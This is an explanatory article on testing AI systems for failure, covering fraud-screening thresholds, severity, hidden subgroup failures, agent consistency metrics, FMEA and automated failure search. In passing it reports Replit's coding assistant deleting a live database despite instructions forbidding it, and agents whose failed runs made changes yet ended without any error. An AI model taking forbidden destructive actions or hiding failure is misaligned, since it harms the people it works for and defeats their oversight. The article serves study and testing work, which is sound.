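# Testing AI systems for failure: decision thresholds, abuse testing and fallback under low confidence

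## The parts of a deployed AI system and the words used for its failures

Testing an AI system for failure means finding the ways it produces unacceptable results, measuring how often each happens and how much harm it causes, and deciding what the system should do instead. The practice borrows heavily from reliability engineering, the older discipline of predicting how machines break down in use. It applies to any software in which a machine-learning model's output has an effect in the world, such as a bank's system declining a payment, a chatbot telling a customer the refund rules, or an agent (a language model that can operate other software on its own) issuing the refund. An average score such as "95% accurate" doesn't show which cases went wrong or who was harmed. Testers therefore need more exact terms, most of which refer to a point in the chain from input to action.

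The model is only one part of that chain. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a neural-network model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus further components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction, treating models as essential components of AI systems that "do not constitute AI systems on their own". This distinction can determine who is to blame for a failure. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted the developers of the application AlienChat for producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of the application had elicited the material.

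### From input to action

A system that screens card payments while the customer waits receives details such as the amount, the shop and the card's recent history. A model uses these to produce an output, "fraud" or "genuine", and a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely that output is to be right. Fraud screening usually combines the two into a single estimated probability of fraud. The system compares this probability with a decision threshold, the score at which it switches from one action to another, and then blocks the payment or lets it through. If the score is missing or too uncertain to act on, the system needs a fallback, which is an action it takes in place of its normal one. It may decline to decide (abstention), pass the case to a person or another model (deferral), ask for more information, or stop safely.

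Radar, the screening product of the payments company Stripe, follows this pattern. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar can attach a score from 0 to 99 to each payment. By default, a score of 65 or more means elevated risk and 75 or more means high risk. Radar blocks high-risk payments and allows elevated-risk ones, though merchants on some plans can send the latter to a person for review. Merchants can also set rules that require extra authentication from the customer.

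Any part of a deployed AI system can fail, and even a sound model may receive incomplete input. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming agent, to clear the model's old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn as well. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

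Model output is the part of the system most people have in mind when they talk about AI errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites the Air Canada chatbot that gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The same model weakness can cause different failures depending on the rest of the system. In the examples from *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI), a general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and an agent might issue the wrong refund.

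A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If only half of the payments scored 0.9 for fraud prove fraudulent, the model is poorly calibrated, and anyone who reads 0.9 as a 90% chance of fraud will overestimate the risk. The same model may still score most frauds above most genuine payments, which testers call discrimination, so calibration needs separate tests.

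The same model can give good or bad results depending on the threshold somebody chose. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics* has a toy example with ten payments, two of them fraudulent. The frauds score 0.9 and 0.35, and the highest-scoring genuine payments score 0.45 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 catches one fraud and stops no genuine payments, while a threshold of 0.3 catches both frauds but also stops two genuine payments. People may also have reasons to want a worse setting. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* revealed that British police forces successfully lobbied to keep using a face-matching system with a known bias against women, young people and ethnic minorities. They had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

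A failure can also come after the model and the threshold, when people act on a false alert even though a human check has caught it. Baltimore County's schools in Maryland use software from the company Omnilert that searches camera images for guns. The East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun* explained that the system is designed so that trained reviewers validate or cancel each alert, and only validated alerts go to the police. In October 2025 the software flagged a student who was holding a bag of chips. Safety staff quickly determined that there was no weapon, but armed police still handcuffed and searched the student, according to the AI Incident Database's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025). Government Technology reported that school administrators who had received the alert had tipped off the officers.

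The fallback is the part designers can most easily forget, because it seldom runs. When an error stops Radar from scoring a payment, Stripe reports the risk as "unknown", and in the sample record the payment goes through. This is defensible for a shop that wants to keep selling during a fault, but it lets payments through unscreened. A fallback that works should count as a success. Pan and colleagues argue that a system behaves reliably when it detects gaps in its own reasoning and then abstains or hands the case to a person, even though it has not finished the task.

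For an agent, the chain becomes a loop because the result of each action comes back as the next input. The agent can then fail in new ways, by picking the wrong tool, relying on stale memory or retrying without end. Sometimes a system fails even though each part did roughly what it was built to do. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents it as current, the technician accepts it, and the repair is wrong.

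### Four outcomes and their costs

Suppose the payment screener handles 100,000 payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. A missed fraud costs $200, a wrongly blocked payment $10 and a human check $4. Leaving human checks aside for now, each payment is either fraudulent or legitimate, and the system either allows or blocks it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The payment is fraudulent | The payment is genuine |
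|---|---|---|
| **The system blocks it** | True positive: a fraud stopped | False positive: an honest customer turned away, at a cost of $10 |
| **The system approves it** | False negative: a fraud missed, at a cost of $200 | True negative: an ordinary sale |

"Positive" here means that the thing the system looks for, such as fraud, a gun or a harmful request, is present. A false positive, such as the alert over the bag of chips, is an action on a case that did not call for it. A false negative is a failure to act on a case that called for action.

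The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly positive. In the example it is 200 in 100,000, or 0.2%. A low base rate makes accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right, nearly useless. A screener that approves every payment is right about all 99,800 genuine payments and wrong about the 200 frauds. Its accuracy is 99.8%, yet it stops no fraud and costs $40,000 a day in losses.

The other extreme, blocking every payment, is worse. It prevents all fraud but turns away 99,800 honest customers, at a cost of $998,000 a day. Sending all 100,000 payments to human checkers would cost $400,000, ten times the fraud it could prevent, even if the checkers never made a mistake. The screener saves money only if it is selective, and a formula for the decision threshold uses the three costs to determine how selective it should be.

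The fraud rate in the example is close to that of the data set researchers most often use for card fraud, which has 492 frauds among 284,807 payments, or 0.17% (Hayat and Magnier, 2025, *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*). Across Europe fraud is rarer. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the European Union's banking regulator (EBA) and its central bank (ECB), puts the 2024 rate at 0.015% of all card payments and 0.068% of those made remotely, for instance online. The average fraudulent card payment was €76, well below the $200 in the example. But a missed fraud costs more than the payment itself. The Fraud Detection Handbook also counts further frauds on the same card, customer service and damage to the company's reputation. Using a flat sum for every fraud is therefore still a simplification, and according to the handbook there is no agreement on the right way to measure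 the cost.

A false negative or false positive is the outcome of a single case, while a failure mode is a specific, repeatable way in which a system produces an unacceptable result. For example, thieves often test a stolen card with a small payment before they try to empty it. If the screener regularly approves these payments because the amounts look harmless, that pattern is a failure mode, and it will keep producing false negatives until someone finds it. A miss rate, such as 30% of fraud, doesn't describe a failure mode, but it gives an engineer a reason to look for one.

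Severity is how bad the consequences of a failure are, as distinct from how often it happens. In the example a missed fraud is twenty times as severe as a wrongly blocked payment, whichever of them is more common. Pan and colleagues combine frequency and severity in a simple measure:

risk ≈ probability of a failure × average severity when one occurs

The European Commission's *Article 3* page for the EU AI Act likewise defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For the screener that approves everything, the risk per payment is 0.002 × $200, or 40 cents, which again comes to $40,000 over 100,000 payments. The product is useful for comparisons, but it should not replace the separate figures for probability and severity. Pan and colleagues warn that with agents in particular, most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, and an average over both describes neither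 very well.

### Two things called a threshold

People who work on AI systems use "threshold" for two different numbers. A decision threshold applies to one case at a time. For example, a fraud screener might block a payment if its score is 0.8 or higher. A release criterion applies to the whole system. For example, the screener might be deployed only if it misses at most 20% of frauds in testing. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) call this kind of pass mark an "acceptance criterion" in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, while Singapore AISI uses the term "pass/fail thresholds".

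If a manager asks the team to "raise the threshold", one engineer may raise the blocking score from 0.8 to 0.9, which lets more fraud through, while another sets a stricter release criterion, which is meant to let less through. Operators may change a decision threshold whenever business needs change. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, for instance, describes how merchants on some Radar plans can choose settings that maximise protection, maximise revenue or balance the two, and the blocking thresholds change accordingly. A release criterion, however, must be set before testing starts, or the team can adopt whatever failure rate it measured.

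### Testing the model and testing the system

A release criterion must also specify what it applies to, because a good result for a model does not carry over to the system around it. The Claude Code bug was one of three product changes that made its work worse in March and April 2026. The other two were a lower default for how much the model reasons and an instruction that capped the length of its replies. None of them changed the model's parameters or affected Anthropic's programming interface, which outside developers use to reach the model, so tests run through that interface would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic admits that its own evaluations did not reproduce the complaints at first either. Other effects arise only once people are involved. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that introducing an agent changes who decides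 what and who knows what. A team's performance can then shift even though the technology stays the same. For such reasons, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) treats a benchmark of truthful short answers as evidence about a model, not about the service built on it. But in system tests, the added parts can mask what the model does. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) gives the example of a system that can search the internet, where a test of memory for events measures the ability to search. A team that ran only that test would not learn how weak the model's memory is until the search tool broke.

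## What an average score hides

The people who must act on a test result usually see one number, the share of cases that went right. This average is good for spotting change. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, give the example of a model that drops 20 points on a benchmark after its developers refresh the training data. The drop shows that something broke, whatever the score was. But two systems with the same average can differ in how much harm their failures do, whom those failures affect, whether they happen again on the next try, and whether anyone gets a warning.

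### Severity

Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 office tasks and fail 50, so both score 95%. The first agent's failures are all formatting slips that cost $5 each to fix, or $250 in total. The second agent makes 49 such slips and deletes a database that costs $100,000 to rebuild. Its failures cost $100,245 in total, about 400 times as much as the first agent's.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database in 2025 despite instructions forbidding it. The payment screener's errors also differ in severity, though less widely, but accuracy counts a missed fraud and a wrongly blocked payment as one error each.

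### Failures concentrated in one group

A screener that misses 30% of fraud may be missing nearly all fraud of one kind. Suppose 160 of the day's 200 frauds are large purchases and 40 are small test payments on stolen cards. The screener catches 138 of the large purchases and 2 of the test payments. Its overall catch rate is 140 out of 200, or 70%, and only a separate count for each kind of fraud would show that it missed 95% of the test payments.

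The best-known cases come from medical imaging. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues studied a model that looked for collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, which were the untreated patients whose lives were in danger.

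A radiologist found this pattern by reading the model's mistakes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried labelling subgroups in advance, which showed that a model that detected 98.1% of hip fractures detected only 90.0% of the subtle ones. This method can't reveal a subgroup that nobody thought to label. They then used an algorithm to sort the images into clusters. It largely separated X-rays with drains from those without, but found little of use in a different collection of X-rays.

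The drain problem persists in models newer than those of 2019. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight large pretrained image models. The best reached an AUC of 0.964 for collapsed lungs. When the researchers looked only at small collapses, two of the models found about 96% of those with a visible drain. Without a drain, all eight did no better than guessing until they were retrained for the task, and even then the results were modest.

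An average can also lead a buyer to the wrong model. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested five models that read images and text on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. MedGemma had the highest accuracy, at 69.8%, and Lingshu scored 62.0%. But Lingshu found 67% of the 432 collapsed lungs, while MedGemma found only 38%. Two other models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, found none. Their overall scores of 53% and 52% were already close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the comparison between MedGemma and Lingshu is better evidence that a respectable average can mislead.

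These comparisons depend on someone knowing which groups to compare. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to group images by their visual features and the classifier's predictions. On chest X-rays, it found groups where the classifier's accuracy was below 60%, while accuracy in most groups was near 90%. Splitting the same images by recorded details such as age and sex revealed no group that bad. In a set of skin images, the algorithm found a group of 738 on which the classifier was right only 5% of the time. Only 17 of those lesions were malignant, so nearly all the errors must have been false alarms. Once a system is in use, hospitals often lack even the recorded details. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate attributes such as age and image quality from the image, and calibrate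 the estimates on a small labelled set.

### Different results on the same task

An agent may fail a task today that it completed yesterday. The usual measure of this is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k runs of a task, averaged over the tasks. Yao and colleagues used it in 2024 for tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service.

Two agents can both average 90% but differ in how consistently they succeed. If one has a 90% chance of success on every run of every task, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row, called pass^8, is 0.9^8, or about 43%. If the other always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^8 is 90%.

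The agent with fixed failures is usually easier to manage, because its operator can find the tasks it fails and give them to a person. The agent that fails at random benefits more from second attempts, provided that someone can check the results. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. With k = 8, it is nearly 100% for the agent that fails at random and still 90% for the other. But retries help only where a failed attempt does no harm, unlike, for example, a refund to the wrong customer.

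To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for a task is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With six successes in eight runs and k = 2, the formula gives 15/28, or about 54%. Testers then average this over all tasks. According to *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, the result is a probability for future runs only if the runs are independent and the task and the agent's set-up stay the same. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that success on every observed run does not establish a true success rate of 100%. For example, the agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would pass all eight runs on 43% of its tasks.

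Real agents fall between the two extremes. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) ran eleven models eight times on each of 45 auditing tasks. The best model passed 69% of its runs and had a pass^8 of 44%. If its chance of passing had been 69% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 5%, so its failures must have clustered on particular tasks.

In one setting of *Bank-World*, which has 25 tasks, Gemini solved 19 tasks at least once in eight attempts and Opus solved 17. But Opus solved six tasks in all eight attempts, while Gemini solved none that consistently. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analysis, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one class of tasks, meaning they solved none of those tasks in all three attempts. The failures recurred from one attempt to the next, so running the same agent again would be a poor remedy.

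### Failures that give no warning

Suppose two agents each fail 10 of 100 tasks, so both score 90%. The first flags 12 tasks as doubtful, including 9 of its 10 failures, so a person who checks those 12 misses only one failure. The second flags nothing, so a person would have to check nearly all 100 tasks to do as well.

The X-ray models that failed to detect any collapsed lungs also gave no warning that they might be wrong. Kale and Bajwa report that HuatuoGPT often described collapsed lungs as well expanded. Qwen's average confidence in its answers about collapsed lungs was 97.6%, but half of those answers were wrong. The models' internal activity did contain some information about the condition. On a second set of X-rays, a simple classifier trained on that activity distinguished collapsed lungs from other cases with an AUC of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.75 for HuatuoGPT. A developer might be able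 to build a warning from this signal, but a doctor reading the answers would not see it.

Agents can also fail without showing an error. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 runs of each. They checked the final state of the databases and, where it mattered, the agent's replies. Many failed runs made valid changes to the records and ended without an error, so an operator who watched only for error messages would have counted them as successes.

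### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure these properties separately. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure | Change over 24 months |
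|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and cost about the same | Little improvement |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models already near the maximum for faults and formats; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, which reflects both | Calibration clearly better; discrimination better on tau-bench but not on GAIA |
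| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule and how severe the violations are | Markedly fewer violations in recent models |

The researchers tested the models on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them. Such errors distort measures of confidence as well as accuracy, because an agent that solves a task and is rightly confident will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

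Each agent ran every task five times. The researchers set randomness to zero for models that had such a setting. They also had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. In separate runs, they changed data formats or injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into tool calls with a probability of 0.2. After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether it had broken any rules.

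Outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent with a 90% chance of success on every run would score about 0.64, and the agent that always fails the same tasks would score 1. Each robustness metric is accuracy under disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1, so a fall in accuracy from 60% to 54% gives 0.9.

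Overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved, but most models remained badly overconfident on tau-bench.

The high scores for handling faults may partly reflect an easy test. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If the real software matches the pseudocode, only about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent.

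Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall score but leave safety out. They argue that an average would hide the worst violations because they are rare. Their safety score is 1 minus risk, where risk is again probability times average severity. An agent that caused the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks, and none otherwise, would score 0.99. Including such a high safety score would raise the overall score of almost any agent. They therefore treat safety as a separate constraint, so that gains elsewhere cannot offset a decline in safety.

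### How far the case against averages goes

More capable models might remove the problem. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails would also be perfectly consistent, but they note that current agents are far from that point. Newer results offer some evidence that capability helps. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of runs and had a pass^20 of 47.5%. The weaker Qwen3.8-27B passed 51.7% of runs but had a pass^20 of only 10.9%. The stronger model therefore kept much more of its average score when it had to succeed every time.

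More capability does not fix every failure, though. Kale and Bajwa also tested larger versions of two of their X-ray models. The larger MedGemma found 57% of collapsed lungs, up from 38%. The larger Qwen, with ten times as many parameters, found 4%, up from none, even though it improved overall. A team that upgrades its model would have to test for the old failures again to know whether they were gone.

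The evidence from Rabanser and colleagues is also narrow, as they acknowledge. They used two benchmarks and one agent design for each. There were 26 airline tasks, so each accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. The larger studies of auditing and business tasks, which cover newer models, confirm that agents are inconsistent. But they do not test whether reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy over two years, so that claim still rests mainly on the two benchmarks.

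A deeper objection is that the problem is how errors are weighted, not averaging. Expected cost is also an average, and it clearly separates the two office agents, at 25 cents per task for one and about $100 for the other. Accuracy is an average that gives every error the same weight. Expected cost can also account for other properties. A hospital can assign a higher cost to a missed collapse in an untreated patient, and an airline can assign a cost to giving two customers different answers to the same question.

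This is right in principle, but someone has to choose the weights, and the choice matters a lot. In Rabanser and colleagues' safety score, a violation in the highest category counts four times as much as one in the lowest, but in the office example the deleted database cost as much as 20,000 formatting slips. Weights also can't help with a subgroup that nobody has identified.

A measured average can entirely miss rare, very large losses, which makes them even harder to assess. If an agent causes a $1 million loss once in 10,000 tasks, the expected cost is $100 per task, but there is about a 90% chance that the loss won't occur in a test of 1,000 tasks. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that where losses can be this extreme, evaluators should study the worst outcomes instead of the mean. This argument is much stronger for an agent with permission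 to delete the company's records than for the payment screener, where average cost is a sensible guide to decisions because losses are small, frequent and fairly well known.

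## Listing the ways a system can fail and testing each one

A team can look for failures that nobody has identified yet by describing the conditions the system is meant for, listing the ways it could fail, and writing at least one test for each. Engineers used this method on aircraft and cars long before anyone applied it to AI.

### The operating envelope

The operating envelope is the set of conditions under which a system is supposed to work. Pan and colleagues include in it the intended users, the expected inputs, the tools the system relies on, and the amount of change or hostile use it should withstand. The payment screener's envelope might cover online payments of $1 to $5,000, in dollars or euros, on cards with at least 30 days of history. Two further conditions might be that 0.1% to 0.5% of payments are fraudulent and that each score arrives within 200 milliseconds.

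Every limit leaves some cases outside it, such as a card issued yesterday. The team can either widen the envelope and test those cases, or send them to a fallback. The envelope also limits how long test results stay valid. Pan and colleagues count evidence as valid only while conditions remain materially unchanged, so adding a third currency would call for new tests.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

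Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a procedure for listing failures before they happen. It starts from the parts of a system and works forward to the consequences, whereas fault-tree analysis starts from a bad outcome and works back to its causes. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) gives a generic version in six steps:

1. List the functions the system must perform.
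2. For each function, list the ways it could fail (the failure modes).
3. Find the causes of each mode.
4. Work out the effects, both on the part that fails and on the whole system.
5. Rate the severity of the effects, the likelihood of the failure and the difficulty of detecting it.
6. Choose actions that prevent the failure or limit the damage.

Ratings usually run from 1 to 10. The detection scale runs opposite to what its name suggests, so a 10 means the team would almost certainly not notice the failure in time. Three rows for the payment screener could look like this:

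| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Detection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test payments on stolen cards go through | The model learned mostly from large frauds | A thief learns that the card works and empties it | 3 | 10 | 8 | Count recent small payments on each card; measure the catch rate for them separately |
| Payments go through without a score | The scoring service stops responding and the fallback approves everything | About six extra frauds succeed in an hour | 5 | 6 | 4 | Hold large unscored payments for a person |
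| The system blocks every payment at one shop | A software update at the shop sends amounts in cents, so $40 looks like $4,000 | 2,000 honest customers can't pay that day | 7 | 3 | 4 | Compare amounts with the shop's usual range; raise an alert when its block rate jumps |

Only the first of these is a weakness of the model, and a team of data scientists might easily miss the other two. A checklist of places to look can help. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) divides an AI system into 11 layers, from hardware and power supply up to the reasoning of agents. One layer is monitoring, which can fail silently or produce so many alerts that people stop reading them. Language models can also draft entries. A review, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), finds that they can suggest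 new failures but that their ratings are inconsistent, so a person still has to check the results.

People rate failures inconsistently too. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre first rated 34 failure modes individually, and for half of the modes, their scores on at least one scale differed by more than five points. They settled the final scores in a meeting. Written criteria should narrow such gaps. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the severity of agent failures by how widely the harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting, and whether someone could detect the problem first. The last criterion overlaps with FMEA's detection rating, so a team using both would count detection twice.

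### Why the ratings should not be multiplied

In traditional FMEA, the team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000 and deals with the highest numbers first. The rows above score 240, 120 and 84.

The priority number can mislead because its ratings are ordinal, meaning they give an order but no amounts. A severity of 6 is worse than a 3, but not necessarily twice as bad. In the running example, the screener misses 38 test payments a day at $200 each, or about $2.8 million a year. A one-hour outage every month would cost about $14,000 a year, and blocking the shop for two days a year would cost $40,000. The priority number makes the missed payments look twice as urgent as the outage, though they cost about 200 times as much. It also ranks the outage above the blocked shop, which would cost nearly three times as much.

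*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes further problems. Only 120 of the 1,000 numbers can occur, and very different failures can share the same one. Ratings of 3, 8 and 8, with severity listed first, give 192, as do 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first product but only 24 to the second, although the second failure was already much more severe. Worryingly, unnecessary breathing coaching (severity 5) scored 400 on the radiotherapy centre's list, while overriding a failed check of the radiation dose (severity 9) scored 360.

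One alternative is to add the ratings instead of multiplying them. This makes sense if each extra point multiplies the underlying amount by a fixed factor, such as ten times the cost, because the ratings then act as logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the amounts. The international standard for FMEA has included this version since 2018. But Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, point out that the sum has only 28 possible values, so ties are far more common. They conclude that no simple formula removes every defect and that multiplying the ratings is still suitable in many cases.

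That seems too generous where the team can estimate costs, as it can for payments. A team that can't estimate them can assign a response to each level of severity. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts four levels from a US military standard. A catastrophic failure stops automated processing, and a critical one requires human review before anyone relies on the result. People sample marginal failures from time to time, and software handles negligible ones. A low likelihood rating then can't move a catastrophic failure down the list.

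### From a row to a test

Each row gives a cause and an effect, so a tester can create the cause and look for the effect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a scheme with three types of test for software that handles language. They tried it on commercial programs from 2019 that judged whether a text was positive or negative.

A minimum-function test uses simple cases with known answers. The researchers used a template to write sentences such as "I didn't love the food", and Google's program got 76.4% of them wrong. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output. When the researchers swapped one place name for another in tweets to airlines, 20.8% of the program's predictions changed. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding an insult made the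 program's output noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

The programs are now out of date, but the scheme applies to other systems. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) draws on it to test language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. For the payment screener, a minimum-function test could send ten $1 payments on one card to ten shops within five minutes, which the system should stop. An invariance test could change the cardholder's name, which should not change the result. A directional test could add several declined attempts to the card's history, which should not lower the fraud score.

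Testers can run invariance and directional tests without knowing which payments were fraudulent, so they can use yesterday's traffic before customers have reported any fraud. These tests aren't enough on their own, because a screener that gave every payment the same score would pass all of them.

In Ribeiro and colleagues' user study, people with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. Much of the benefit probably comes from its grid of abilities and test types, because testers can see from the empty cells what they haven't tried.

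**Perturbed inputs.** Testers can also introduce more and more typos, rewordings and format changes to find the point at which a system that works on clean examples fails.

**Tool and data faults.** Pan and colleagues distinguish crashes, omissions and wrong values. To test for each in the payment screener, testers could switch off the scoring service, leave out the card's history, or send amounts in cents. Wrong values need particular attention because nothing reports an error. Rabanser and colleagues injected timeouts and server errors, but routine maintenance can also cause failures. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines whether restarts, replacements and shutdowns break agents that are otherwise running correctly. A tester could restart a refund agent just after it has paid a customer and check that it doesn't pay again.

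Faults in the connections between a system's parts can hide other problems. Boston and colleagues planted errors in sets of accounting documents and ran an early-stage auditing system 220 times. Their monitors could not distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones because integration defects in the system masked the difference. A team that finds such defects should fix them before drawing conclusions from more detailed tests.

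**Boundary and out-of-scope inputs.** Pan and colleagues advise testing typical conditions first and then the edges of the envelope, where failures become more likely or more severe. For the screener, the edges are payments of exactly $1 and $5,000, and cards with 29 and 30 days of history. Testers should also try inputs outside the envelope, such as a payment in yen. The correct result there is usually the fallback, in which case a confident score counts as a failure even if it happens to be right.

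Clustering algorithms have found groups of medical images on which a model performed poorly, and similar algorithms could group together the test payments that the screener missed. But an algorithm that examines thousands of groups will find some that look bad by chance, so the team should confirm each finding on new data.

Past incidents give testers real failures to test for. After the Claude Code bug, for example, an obvious test is to leave a session idle for more than an hour and check over several later turns that the model's reasoning is still there. Pan and colleagues recommend a formal loop in which a team records each failure, finds the cause, makes a repair and compares the failure record before and after. The test should include variations on the incident, because a repair may fix the original case but not similar ones.

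### Using language models to search for failures

Writing all these tests by hand takes a long time, but language models can now do much of the work. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used language models to investigate 22 agent configurations, each a model combined with the software that runs it. They started with 14 tasks from 10 benchmarks, in areas including coding, spreadsheet work, customer service and law.

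A language model wrote a new test based on a benchmark task that the agent had failed. The test included a working environment, a reference solution and a program that checked the result. The program had to accept the reference solution and reject an attempt that did nothing. A second model reviewed the test for shortcuts and missing instructions. The agent then attempted the test up to three times per environment.

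When the agent failed, a language model proposed an explanation of what the agent did wrong and what condition triggered it. For some of these explanations, the system built "sibling" tasks that kept the suspected trigger but changed the subject, data or file format. The researchers called an error agent behaviour if there were at least three siblings and the error recurred in at least two-thirds of them. The system then grouped similar failures and described what they had in common.

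The search produced 1,244 failures and 536 descriptions. In one group of failures, agents kept researching until the run ended and never created the file they were supposed to deliver. In another, they handed the customer to a human and skipped the closing steps the task still required. Two people checked the descriptions of 30 failures. On average, they accepted 90% of the descriptions and correctly rejected 83% of similar but wrong ones.

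In the sibling tests, only 20 of the 94 explanations with enough siblings to judge met the standard for agent behaviour. Another 26 recurred less often, and 48 never recurred. A plausible account of one failed run is therefore weak evidence of a failure mode. Many of the 536 descriptions may also cover one-off errors, since the groups averaged only about two failures each.

The tests were often faulty. Of 1,451 attempts to build a test, the automatic check rejected 349 and the reviewing model rejected another 638. The most common defect was a shortcut that let a system pass without doing the work. Tests built by people have problems as well. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) identified 57 ways benchmarks could mislead their users, and all 26 benchmarks it examined carried significant risk in at least one respect. A team that finds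 a failure should check the test before repairing the system.

### Why a search cannot give a failure rate

A failure rate needs a denominator, such as all the payments in a day, and a sample chosen without regard to whether the system fails on it. Testers searching for failures instead choose cases because the system is likely to fail on them. If they try only small test payments on stolen cards, the screener fails 95% of the time. On a normal day, it misses 30% of all fraud, and missed frauds make up 0.06% of all payments.

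The measured error rate can depend greatly on the search method. In *ProbeLLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran three methods against the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, starting from the same general-knowledge benchmark. The model got 46% of the questions wrong with one method, 67% with another and 86% with ProbeLLM. ProbeLLM is designed to produce a high error rate by tracking which earlier questions led to further errors and returning to them more often.

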